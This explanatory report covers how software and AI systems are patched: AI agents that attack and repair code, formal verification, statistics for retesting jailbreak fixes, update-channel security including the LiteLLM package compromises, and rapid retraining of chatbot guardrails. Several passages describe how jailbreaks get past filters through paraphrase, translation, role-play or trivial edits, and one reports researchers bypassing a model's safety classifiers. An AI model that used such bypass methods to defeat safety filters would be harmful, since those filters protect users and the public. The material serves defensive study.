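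Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the first. They graded the final patches with a separate set of exploits that neither agent had seen. P2PATCH's patches blocked 84.7% of those that the official fixes block, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass. Attacking the patches helped, but some exploits still worked when the attacking agent gave up.

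Official fixes can also leave such gaps. Plexus-utils is a Java library that can unpack archives. An attacker could name a file in an archive so that the library wrote it outside the intended folder. A fix in 2016 checked whether the file's full path began with the folder's path. But if the folder was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL also passed, because its path begins with /tmp/x/target. The developers changed the check more than nine years later to include the separator after the folder's name. The original exploit failed throughout that time, so replaying it would not have revealed the gap.

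In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that a failed search for exploits is only weak evidence that none exist. Serious flaws often require a long chain of unusual conditions to trigger, and a defender with a limited budget can't explore every chain. An attacker may search elsewhere or use a stronger model. Livshits also warns that next year's models may break code that withstands today's, so one round of attacks on a patch isn't enough for software that will stay in use.

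### What changed besides the flaw?

Testers can also run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and list every difference in the results. Suppose the developer of the example server made a second mistake and rejected names of 16 bytes or more, although a 16-byte name fits. Running both versions on a 16-byte name would show that it used to work and now doesn't. Regression tests that use only short names would miss this.

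However, the comparison wouldn't reveal that the import feature is still vulnerable. It shows only what the patch changed, and a long imported name causes the same overflow in both versions.

If a trusted fix already exists, testers can compare the new patch with that instead. Shen and colleagues gave harmless inputs to programs with an AI-written patch and programs with a reference patch, and checked that both ended in the same state. They first inspected every reference patch by hand, because they found that official security fixes don't always remove the cause of the flaw. This method works well for grading AI systems on old flaws, but a developer fixing a new flaw has no reference patch.

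### Can a tool check every input?

All these tests run the program on particular inputs. A bounded model checker covers every input, but follows the program only for a limited number of steps. It turns those steps into a formula that has a solution only if some input breaks a chosen rule, such as "never write outside the 16 bytes". A program called a solver then searches for a solution. Any solution gives an input that breaks the rule, called a counterexample.

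For the half-patched server, the checker could produce an imported name of 17 bytes if its limit on loop turns is high enough. The function copy_name copies one byte per turn of its loop, so the overflow happens on the 17th turn, and a checker that stops after ten turns misses it. Some checkers can report that a loop might run past the limit, so the developer knows the result is incomplete. The developer also has to include the import feature in the check and choose the right rule.

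*A New Era in Software Security* (Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues, 2023) combines a bounded model checker called ESBMC with a language model. When ESBMC finds a fault, it passes the counterexample and the program's source code to the language model, which rewrites the program. ESBMC then checks the new version.

*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey co-written by the tool's lead developer, reports that this kind of repair succeeded on up to 80% of buffer overflows, like the one in the example server, and faulty uses of pointers (stored memory addresses).

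The 80% figure is a best case, and the C programs in the original experiment were only 20 to 50 lines long. Also, "repaired" means only that ESBMC found no remaining violation of its rules. A version of copy_name that copied nothing would pass, because a memory rule doesn't require the server to store a name. Regression tests would catch that mistake, so the two methods work best together.

Checking can also take too long. Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024), in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, ran ESBMC on nearly 26,000 C programs that implement small neural networks, after making small automatic changes to their code. They stopped each check after five minutes, and a fairly large share of the programs were labelled "unknown". An automatic repair system that treated "unknown" as "safe" would install unverified patches. In programs with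 several threads, ESBMC also considers only a fixed number of switches between threads, so it can miss a fault that appears only after more switches.

### What does a proof establish?

A proof can cover any number of steps. For the server, the developer could move the length check into copy_name itself, so that the function refuses any name longer than 16 bytes. The developer can then prove in a few lines that the function never writes past the 16th byte. The function starts at position 0, moves forward one byte per turn and stops at the end of the name, which is at most 16 bytes long.

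This argument covers both paths, and any path a developer adds later, because every name has to pass through copy_name. The same proof would fail for the original patch, since nothing limits the length of an imported name. ESBMC can automate such arguments with *k*-induction, which shows that a rule holds for the first *k* steps, and that whenever it has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds for the next step.

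However, a proof shows only that the code follows the rule somebody wrote down. The proof about copy_name doesn't prevent a user from putting malicious web code in a 12-byte name. It also assumes that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies.

Livshits thinks people are the weak point in this process. He describes Astrogator, a system that translates a user's request into a precise description, asks the user to confirm it and checks AI-written code against it. Astrogator verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones, so people still had to judge some of the rest. Livshits doubts that developers who habitually accept whatever code an AI writes will study such descriptions carefully. His concern is fair for casual programming, but it matters less for a function like copy_name, whose rule takes one line and rarely changes.

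### Must developers prove everything again after each update?

Proving a large program correct can take years, so developers need a way to reuse most of the proof after an update. In incremental verification, each component has a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees in return. The proof of the whole program depends only on these contracts, not on how each component works inside.

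The contract for copy_name might guarantee that the function either stores the full name and reports success, or stores nothing and reports an error, and that it never accesses other memory. If a developer rewrites copy_name to run faster, they need to prove only that the new version meets the same contract, because the proofs for the sign-up form and the import feature still hold.

Suppose the new version instead cuts long names to 16 bytes and reports success. It is still memory-safe, but it breaks the contract. Two users whose names start with the same 16 bytes could end up with the same name, and a part of the server that identifies users by name might confuse them. The developer would have to write a new contract and recheck every component that relies on the old one.

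The operating-system kernel seL4 is a well-documented example of how much work this can save. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described a proof that the kernel's C code matches its specification. Updating the proof after small optimisations that didn't affect the kernel's visible behaviour took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. One new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and implement and less than a week of one person's time to verify.

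Another change altered less than 5% of the code but took about a year of one person's work to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The number of lines in a patch is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify.

Amazon has automated part of this work for its encryption library s2n. Andrey Chudnov and colleagues wrote in 2018 that tools reran the proofs each time the code changed, with little or no help from the developers.

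Old programs are harder, because their owners may have lost the source code or the tools needed to rebuild them. DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme aims to repair such programs in critical systems by changing as little of the compiled code as possible, and to provide strong evidence that the rest still works as before.

Many security patches may be small enough for incremental verification. Livshits argues that most vulnerability fixes are only one or two lines long and stay within a single function. But some serious flaws, including all six in 1Password's study, need changes in several files.

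### How many clean retests are enough?

A trained model has no components with contracts of this kind, and its answers can vary between runs, so developers usually have to rely on repeated testing to check a repair.

After a developer trains a chatbot to resist a particular jailbreak, a single refusal is weak evidence that the training worked. A jailbreak that still works 30% of the time will fail on a single retest 70% of the time. Majumdar and Chavan say that a claim to have repaired such a system must state an acceptable failure probability and give evidence for it.

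If the jailbreak works with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%, the developer needs so many clean retests that a jailbreak with *p* = 0.1% would fail every time with a probability of at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The developer therefore needs 2,995 clean retests. If the plan allows for one success among the retests, the same claim takes about 4,740.

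Even if each try has only a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that probability below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per try, *p*, to about 0.001%, and would need about 298,000 retests without a success to show this with 95% confidence. Limiting how many times a user can try may take less work than running that many tests.

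The calculation also assumes that the developer can recognise every successful attack. If an automatic judge misses one in ten harmful answers, the developer needs 3,328 retests instead of 2,995. If the developer tests 100 jailbreaks that each still work 0.1% of the time, about five will pass 2,995 retests each by chance.

A retest result applies only to one jailbreak against one version of the system. It doesn't cover paraphrases of that jailbreak, and further training can change the failure rate, so the developer has to retest after each model update.

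### How can each update preserve earlier fixes?

Majumdar and Chavan's theorems assume that each update keeps earlier fixes, but a developer who tests an update against only the newest attack can't know whether it does. Suppose a filter blocks 50 known attacks, and the developer retrains it to stop a 51st. The retrained filter stops the 51st but lets the seventh through. A developer who tested it against only the 51st would approve the update.

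To prevent this, Majumdar and Chavan propose a verification contract for the whole filter. The developer keeps two growing collections. *A*ₜ contains the attacks confirmed by round *t*, and *B*ₜ contains benign prompts that the filter should let through. If *c*(*x*) = 1 means that the updated filter blocks prompt *x*, the update must satisfy two conditions:

- *c*(*x*) = 1 for every *x* in *A*ₜ
- *c*(*x*) = 0 for every *x* in *B*ₜ

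The first condition would rule out the filter that reopened the seventh attack, and the second would rule out a filter that blocks everything. Majumdar and Chavan built a small working version in the proof language Lean, using attacks from garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses.

They also recommend keeping a record of each failure that includes the conversation, the system's response, the versions involved, the policy it violated and the standard for judging it. Otherwise, a developer might appear to fix a failure just by changing how the judge labels it.

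Whether a prompt is harmful depends on its context. If the same sentence appears in both collections without that context, no filter can satisfy the contract. If someone adds a harmless prompt to *A*ₜ by mistake, every future filter would have to block it, so developers need a way to correct the collections without quietly dropping real attacks.

The number of tests per attack depends on whether the system's output is random. A filter that always gives the same answer to the same prompt needs one test per attack. If the output is random and each attack needs 2,995 retests, a collection of 10,000 attacks requires about 30 million runs for every update. Developers would probably have to reserve all 2,995 retests for the most dangerous attacks.

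### Why isn't a list of known attacks enough?

A filter could satisfy the contract by storing every prompt in *A*ₜ and blocking only exact copies, but an attacker could get past it by adding a space. The half-patched server has the same weakness. It meets a contract that contains only the 40-byte sign-up name and a few short names, because the contract doesn't include a long imported name.

For the server, the developer can define the family of attacks as any name longer than 16 bytes, whatever path it takes. The proof about copy_name then covers every attack in the family, including those nobody has tried. A chatbot's developer might want to block every request for help with building a bomb, but has no exact rule for which texts count. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that extending the guarantee to a family would require specifying the family and giving an argument that covers all of it.

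Without such an argument, developers can estimate how well a repair generalises by testing it on attacks they didn't use to build it, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did with their separate exploits. Suppose a program generates paraphrases of a jailbreak at random. The developer trains a filter on 500 of them and tests it on 2,995 new ones. If the filter blocks them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of the paraphrases this program generates. An attacker who uses another method, such as translating the request into another language, may still get through far more often.

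## How does a system know that an update is genuine and safe to install?

Even a good patch can reach users in altered form or not reach them at all. The channel that delivers updates is also a target, because machines run what arrives through it, often automatically and with high privileges. An attacker who controls the channel can therefore change every system it serves without finding a flaw in any of them.

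### An AI package that attackers hijacked twice

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models from many providers, so it often holds the company's access keys for all those providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index where Python programmers download packages. The added code searched each machine it ran on for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

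The attackers got in through a security tool. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that five days earlier, the same group had released a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. They also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in automated pipelines. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM releases to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) follows the campaign through several other tools, including a second security scanner, to another Python package, telnyx, on 27 March. Attackers can use credentials stolen from one project's users to compromise another project.

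PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours 32 minutes before it quarantined them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure fits the download count better, because at LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would bring only 68,000 installs of all versions. PyPI's window would bring about 258,000, so nearly half of all installs fetched the newest version automatically. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its official Docker image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components.

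LiteLLM stopped releasing software for a week and, according to the notes for LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, rebuilt its release pipeline from scratch with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. Even so, LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0, so anyone who checked the signature that day would have found nothing wrong.

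### How does The Update Framework work?

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a public specification for delivering updates safely even if attackers control the download server or steal some of the keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

TUF relies on digital signatures. The publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. TUF divides the signing among four roles with separate keys. Each role signs a small file of metadata (information about the updates) with a version number and an expiry date. A machine looking for an update goes through these files in order.

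1. It starts from a root file that came with the software. This file lists the keys for every role and how many of them must sign, which is the role's threshold. If there is a newer root file, the machine accepts it only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file, which an automated process signs again at short intervals. This file gives the version number and usually the hash of the current snapshot file. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.)
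3. The snapshot file lists the current version number of each targets file.
4. The targets file lists the size and hash of each update.
5. The machine downloads the update and installs it only if the size and hash match.

Suppose a company distributes its chatbot server this way. Version 5 has a serious flaw, and the company releases version 6 on 2 March to fix it. An attacker controls a customer's network connection but has none of the company's keys.

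In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps the customer on version 5. On 1 March the attacker saves a copy of the genuine timestamp file, then answers every later check for updates with that copy. The signature is valid, so the customer's machine accepts the file and finds no new version. Without an expiry date, this could continue for years while the machine appears fully patched. If the file expires after 24 hours, the first check after that fails, and the machine reports a possible freeze attack.

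A rollback attack tries to make a machine accept an older version than the one it has. Suppose another customer has already installed version 6, and the attacker sends that customer's machine the saved timestamp file a few hours before it expires. The file is still within its expiry date, but the machine has stored the version number of the last timestamp file it accepted. If that number is 311 and the saved file is number 310, the machine rejects the file. A newly installed machine has no stored number to compare, so it must rely on the expiry date alone.

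These checks detect interference, but they can't stop someone who controls the connection from blocking updates. They show that the customer's machine may be out of date, and its owner then has to get the update another way or disconnect the machine.

### What if the attacker steals a key?

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, because an automated process needs it all day. A thief could use it to put fresh dates on the old list, which would extend the freeze until the old snapshot file expired. The thief still couldn't install malware, since only the targets role can approve an update. TUF therefore requires that the keys machines ultimately rely on to verify the files they install stay offline.

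A threshold protects these more valuable keys. Suppose the company requires signatures from three of its five keys, and each key has an independent 5% chance of theft in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. But if all five keys sit on the same build server, a thief can take them all in one break-in. The TUF specification warns that safe recovery is almost impossible once attackers have enough root keys, because they may already have installed malware on the machines that need the new keys.

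Attackers can also use the version check to block genuine updates. In a fast-forward attack, an attacker who has stolen the right keys publishes metadata with a huge version number, and machines then reject all genuine updates as too old. To recover, the company replaces the stolen keys, and its customers' machines delete the stored version numbers for the timestamp and snapshot files.

But expiry dates require constant re-signing, which Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls by far the most controversial part of TUF, since it protects against a fairly narrow threat. If the company's signing process breaks down on a Friday evening and its timestamp files last 24 hours, every customer's machine will refuse updates by Sunday. A week-long expiry would avoid this, but it would also let a freeze attack go unnoticed for up to a week.

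The update checker needs patches like any other program. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a flaw in TUF's own implementation in the Go programming language. The implementation performed some of the rollback checks incorrectly, so an attacker could make machines install older versions, which the checks were meant to prevent.

### What does a valid signature leave unproved?

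A valid signature doesn't show that the update is harmless, that nobody had broken into the signer's computer or that the patch works. Langflow 1.8.2 would have passed every check in TUF, but it was still vulnerable. Several other methods address some of these problems.

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and which build system produced a package. In March, the malicious LiteLLM packages didn't match the project's public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) uses this mismatch as its main example. PyPI recommends that projects publish directly from a recognised build service, which lets users notice a release that didn't come through the usual process. LiteLLM planned to add provenance after the March attack for this reason. Provenance would have been little help in October, because the malicious version came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

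With reproducible builds, the same source code always produces exactly the same package, so independent groups can build it themselves and compare hashes. This would expose malware added on the build server. The software company SolarWinds was attacked this way in 2020, and up to 18,000 customers received a correctly signed update containing a backdoor. Comparing hashes wouldn't help if the attacker had changed the source code, since every group would build the same malware.

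A transparency log is a public list of signatures or releases that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly remove entries from. Suppose a thief signs a malicious version of an update and sends it to only one victim. If the victim's machine accepts only updates that appear in the log, the thief has to list the malicious version publicly, where the real developers can notice a release they didn't make. The log helps only if somebody is watching it, and the victim may install the update before anyone notices.

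Such logs also support signing without a permanent key. The signer proves its identity to a certificate service and receives a key that works for a few minutes. LiteLLM adopted this method in November. The method leaves no stored key to steal, but an intruder who controls the pipeline can still request a certificate in its name.

Remote attestation lets an owner check what a machine is running now. A security chip records a hash of each piece of software as it starts. When the owner asks, the chip signs those hashes together with a random number that the owner has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old answer. An owner with 500 servers could use this to find the three that downloaded a patch but never restarted. The answer is only as reliable as the chip. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic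 and extract secret attestation keys.

### Can the same methods protect models and chips?

A large language model is usually distributed as many files that hold the weights, vocabulary and settings. To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the full list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The recipient can use the signature to check whether somebody replaced a file on the way, which matters because files in some older model formats can run code as soon as a program loads them.

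A signature can't show that the weights are safe. In 2023, Mithril Security edited an open model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Mithril could have given that model a valid signature. Outsiders usually can't check a model by rebuilding it either, because they lack the training data and computing power, and repeated training runs rarely give identical weights.

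Plain model signatures also don't prevent rollback. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to resist a jailbreak and publishes the new weights. An attacker can bring the jailbreak back by replacing them with last month's weights, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the developer needs a version number, as in TUF. Guardrails need one too, since a new model may depend on a new filter. TUF's snapshot file prevents mismatches in ordinary software by listing which versions belong together, and it could do the same for a model and its guardrails.

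An AI chip's manufacturer can store a public key in the chip so that it starts only firmware with a valid signature. The manufacturer can also prevent rollback to older firmware with a monotonic counter, a number in the hardware that can go up but never down. Once the counter reaches 7, the chip won't start firmware version 6. If version 7 then turns out to be faulty, the owner can't return to version 6, so it is safer to install version 7 and test it for a while before raising the counter.

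Some proposals for AI governance make this harder, because the attacker may be the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report their location, or that would work only with a licence. An owner who wanted to escape such controls would have a reason to refuse a firmware update that closed a loophole, in effect carrying out a freeze attack on their own chip. Expiring licences might prevent this if the regulator renewed them only for chips that attest to current firmware. But the owner also physically has the chip and can tamper with it for months. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection would have to withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-resistant hardware among the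 unsolved problems.

### What if a genuine update does the damage?

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its Falcon software a routine update containing new rules for recognising attacks. Falcon's code supplied 20 pieces of information to compare with the rules, but one new rule used a 21st. Falcon therefore read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed the whole computer because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

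CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The crashed machines often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand, one computer at a time. The update was genuine and unaltered, so checking its signature or provenance would not have stopped it.

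A staged release, in which the developer tries an update on a few canary machines before sending it to everyone, would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program, but this didn't apply to updates to the rules, which went to everyone at once. It has since begun releasing these in stages too. A first stage of 1% would still have crashed about 85,000 computers, so it makes sense to start with the company's own machines.

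Small stages are good at catching faults that affect every machine, but much worse at catching rare ones. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a first stage of 100 randomly chosen machines has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one.

The developer also needs to know what to watch. In July 2026, LiteLLM released a version that broke the reuse of earlier prompts for some customers, and spending rose to two or three times normal. Every request still succeeded and the answers were correct, so a health check that counted errors would have passed this version. Another faulty LiteLLM release, in September, ran out of memory only when a model provider kept failing while a separate database was also unreachable. A short trial would probably miss that combination.

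Automatic recovery can even cause an outage. In April, LiteLLM found that its server froze for 30 to 120 seconds when it lost contact with its main database. During the freeze, the server couldn't answer health checks, so the system managing it treated it as failed and killed it. A brief database problem took down the whole gateway, although the server was supposed to wait for the database and reconnect.

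When an update fails a health check, the system usually returns to the previous version. Some phones and servers keep two copies of their system software so that they can start the old copy without downloading anything if the new one crashes. But undoing a security patch reopens the flaw, so the owner needs some other protection until a corrected patch arrives, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. A developer using TUF can still withdraw a bad version by publishing new metadata that has a higher version number and points to the old file.

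### How long should an owner wait before installing a patch?

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, tried to calculate the best delay. An owner who waits can learn from other people's bad experiences with a patch, but is exposed to attack in the meantime. They recommend installing the patch on the first day *t* for which

*p*_fail(*t*) × *e*_recover + *e*_patch ≤ *p*_breach(*t*) × *e*_breach.

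Here *p*_fail(*t*) is the chance that the patch is bad even though nobody has reported a problem by day *t*, and *p*_breach(*t*) is the chance of a break-in if the owner hasn't patched. The three *e* terms are the costs of recovering from a bad patch, installing the patch and recovering from a break-in.

Beattie and colleagues then examined 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches to study. Developers had revised or withdrawn 20 of those patches, or 18%, and three of the revised patches were faulty too. Half of the 20 problems came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, later summarised the result as about one patch in six being faulty, with most replacements coming within about 30 days. The curve of reported problems bent at 10 and 30 days, so the researchers suggested installing patches at one of those times.

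The recommendation is less well supported than the model. The researchers had no usable figures for *p*_breach, so they based the 10 and 30 days on the record of only 20 bad patches. They acknowledge that more data would help and that each owner's risk of attack is different.

The rule itself is also mistaken. They say the total risk is lowest where the two curves cross, but this isn't generally true. Suppose a bad patch and a break-in cost the same and installation is free. The chance of a bad patch starts at 18% and falls by half a percentage point a day, while the chance of having suffered a break-in starts at zero and rises by one point a day. The curves cross on day 12, when each risk is 12% and the total is 24%. An owner who patched immediately would have faced a total risk of 18%.

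Waiting another day to install a patch is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds. Of the 112 patches studied, ten turned out to be bad in the first 17.5 days, so each day of waiting avoided a bad patch about 0.5% of the time. If a break-in does ten times as much damage as a bad patch, waiting is worthwhile only while the daily chance of a break-in is below about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

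For a server on the open internet with a flaw that attackers are already using, the daily chance is probably far higher than that. Attackers reached Langflow within about 20 hours of disclosure, so a ten-day wait would have been reckless. But most flaws are never exploited, and the old advice may still be reasonable for one of those on an isolated machine. People also discover bad patches faster now, at least when they crash machines. They discovered CrowdStrike's mistake within hours. Even a cautious owner therefore gains less from a long delay, which is a good reason to replace a fixed wait with a brief trial on a few machines.

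Malicious releases are a newer reason to wait. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", in which a developer's tools ignore any package version less than, say, three days old. That would have avoided the March versions of LiteLLM, the telnyx versions that PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes, and LiteLLM's October version, which the company withdrew the same day. But a cooldown also delays security patches, which leaves flaws open for longer. PyPI advises developers to pair cooldowns with a vulnerability scanner, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. This exception depends on a trustworthy way to identify security fixes, since an attacker who could get malware labelled as one would bypass the wait.

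Beattie and colleagues say in a footnote that their delay would become much less effective if everyone adopted it, because nobody would be left to discover the bad patches. This concern applies less strongly to cooldowns, because security researchers scan new packages on PyPI without waiting for victims. But someone still has to install an update first to reveal faults that appear only in real use. A staged release at least lets the developer start with machines that people can do without for an hour.

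## Can a weakness in a trained model be patched?

A developer can usually fix a flaw in an ordinary program by finding the lines responsible and changing them. A language model's answers come from billions of weights, and the same weights affect many different answers. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, there is no single faulty weight to correct.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when Microsoft's red team finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, it may not know how often the prompt works, because the model's answers vary. The team usually can't explain why the prompt worked either, so it can't predict which other prompts would work for the same reason. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Ordinary software flaws are usually easier to reproduce, explain and rate.

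The weakness may also be part of what makes the model useful. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. Training that ability away would make the chatbot much worse.

### What can a developer change instead?

Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses to explain how to launder money, but a customer finds an odd phrasing that gets an answer. The bank has five main options. The speeds below are rough estimates because few companies publish theirs.

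| Repair | Speed | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New guardrail rule | Minutes to hours | The known phrasing and close copies | Blocks harmless messages that match the rule | Yes, until somebody changes the rule |
| Retrained guardrail | A day to a few weeks | Many variants of the known attack | Blocks some harmless messages | Only if later versions also train on the old attacks |
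| Further training of the model | Probably weeks | Some attacks that the guardrail misses | May change unrelated answers | Later training can undo it |
| Narrower permissions | Minutes, if it is a setting | Some of the damage from any attack | The chatbot can do less | Yes, until somebody restores the permission |
| Replacement of the model | Hours, if a substitute is ready | Weaknesses that only the old model had | Users lose whatever the old model did better | The new model may have the same weakness |

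Narrower permissions, covered in the next section, could keep a hijacked chatbot from moving money, though they wouldn't stop the chatbot from explaining money laundering. Most fast repairs are made to the guardrail, because it is small and the bank can retrain it without changing the main model.

### Where did rapid repair of guardrails begin?

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block all similar ones, instead of looking for a defence that withstands every jailbreak. Some of the best defences of the time had failed within hours of their release.

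To test this, the researchers started with a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 similar attempts per strategy, and the researchers used these, along with harmless messages, to build five defences for three chatbots.

Two of the defences, a set of text-matching rules written by a language model and a retrained guardrail, cut the success rate of the attack strategies more than 15-fold after one example of each. The rules did much worse when the attacks changed form. The retrained guardrail cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the original strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions it had not been trained on.

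An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. If an altered jailbreak worked half the time before the repair, it would work about 3.3% of the time afterwards. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would then have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

The retrained guardrail blocked only slightly more harmless messages than the original. Peng and colleagues note that the increase may be larger in practice, because the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection. They also assumed that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens, which is often the hardest part.

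### How does a guardrail learn from its failures?

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that updates a guardrail sold by Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company where some of the researchers work. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion weights that labels each conversation harmful or harmless and gives a reason.

Sangfor's staff used to make every update by hand. Each new threat took them 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle three or four a month. The new system works in six steps.

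1. **Find a failure.** Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. Customers also report new kinds of harmful content, as when a bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling. In addition, the system searches live traffic for groups of conversations unlike anything in the training data.
2. **Confirm it.** A person decides whether the failure is real. The team then describes what the guardrail should block and what it should allow, and adds at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
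3. **Write training data.** Several language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For gambling, the harmless half includes warnings against it, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking every mention of the subject. This takes about five hours.
4. **Check and select.** Another AI agent sends mislabelled examples back for rewriting. The system then runs the current guardrail eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
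5. **Train.** The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the selected data from this round and all earlier rounds. This takes about six hours.
6. **Test.** The system scores the new guardrail out of 100. The score (called F1) falls when the guardrail misses attacks or blocks harmless messages. The update passes if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has not lost more than five points on any earlier one.

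If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system goes back to step 3 and writes new data. If the update narrowly fails, it gets an extra stage of training that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. This stage adds about eight hours. After two failures on the same threat, a person takes over.

The search in step 1 works by measuring distance. The system turns each conversation *x* into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten training examples closest to it. The novelty score *s*(*x*) is the average distance to those ten:

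*s*(*x*) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(*x*, *x*ᵢ)),

where cos is close to 1 for conversations with similar meanings. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when it measures them against each other. About 1% of perfectly familiar traffic would also pass this test, or 10,000 conversations out of a million. The system therefore groups similar conversations and alerts the team only when a group has at least 30 members.

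A search for unusual messages can miss a threat that looks like ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier one that updates only when messages look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the messages did not look unusual. Customer reports can reveal failures that an automatic detector would miss.

### How well did Sangfor's updates work?

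Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats. The system closed 14 of them with no human work beyond the confirmation step. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were also weak in that language.

Ming and colleagues give detection and false-alarm rates for two of the threats.

| Threat | Guardrail | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
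|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | Updated | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks that use role-play | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Jailbreaks that use role-play | Updated | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original guardrail already caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks but also blocked two thirds of the harmless messages in that test, so the update helped legitimate users far more than it improved security.

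Even a false-alarm rate of 1.5% can matter on a busy service. If 100 of every 100,000 messages asked for help with gambling, the updated guardrail would catch about 99 of them, but at the rate measured in the test it would also block about 1,500 harmless messages. The rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower, since the harmless messages in the gambling test probably resemble the harmful ones more than most messages do.

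The updates also worked against attacks from outside Sangfor. Ming and colleagues reproduced three published jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and the final guardrail scored between 92 and 97 on them. But each update did little for unrelated threats. The first update targeted requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and it raised the score on one kind of misinformation only from 22 to 25. The next update targeted that misinformation and raised the score to 99. So the system still has to discover each new kind of threat before it can do much about it.

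Each round took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. The exposure window is longer, because it also includes the time before anyone notices the threat and the release review afterwards. The system handles only single requests and exchanges, so it may miss an attack that builds up over a long conversation.

These are a company's results for its own product, although the researchers have released test sets for six of the threats. A stricter test would let attackers look for new ways past each updated guardrail, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did with software patches.

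### What do Anthropic and OpenAI do now?

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past them. The US government learned of this and placed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended the model for everyone.

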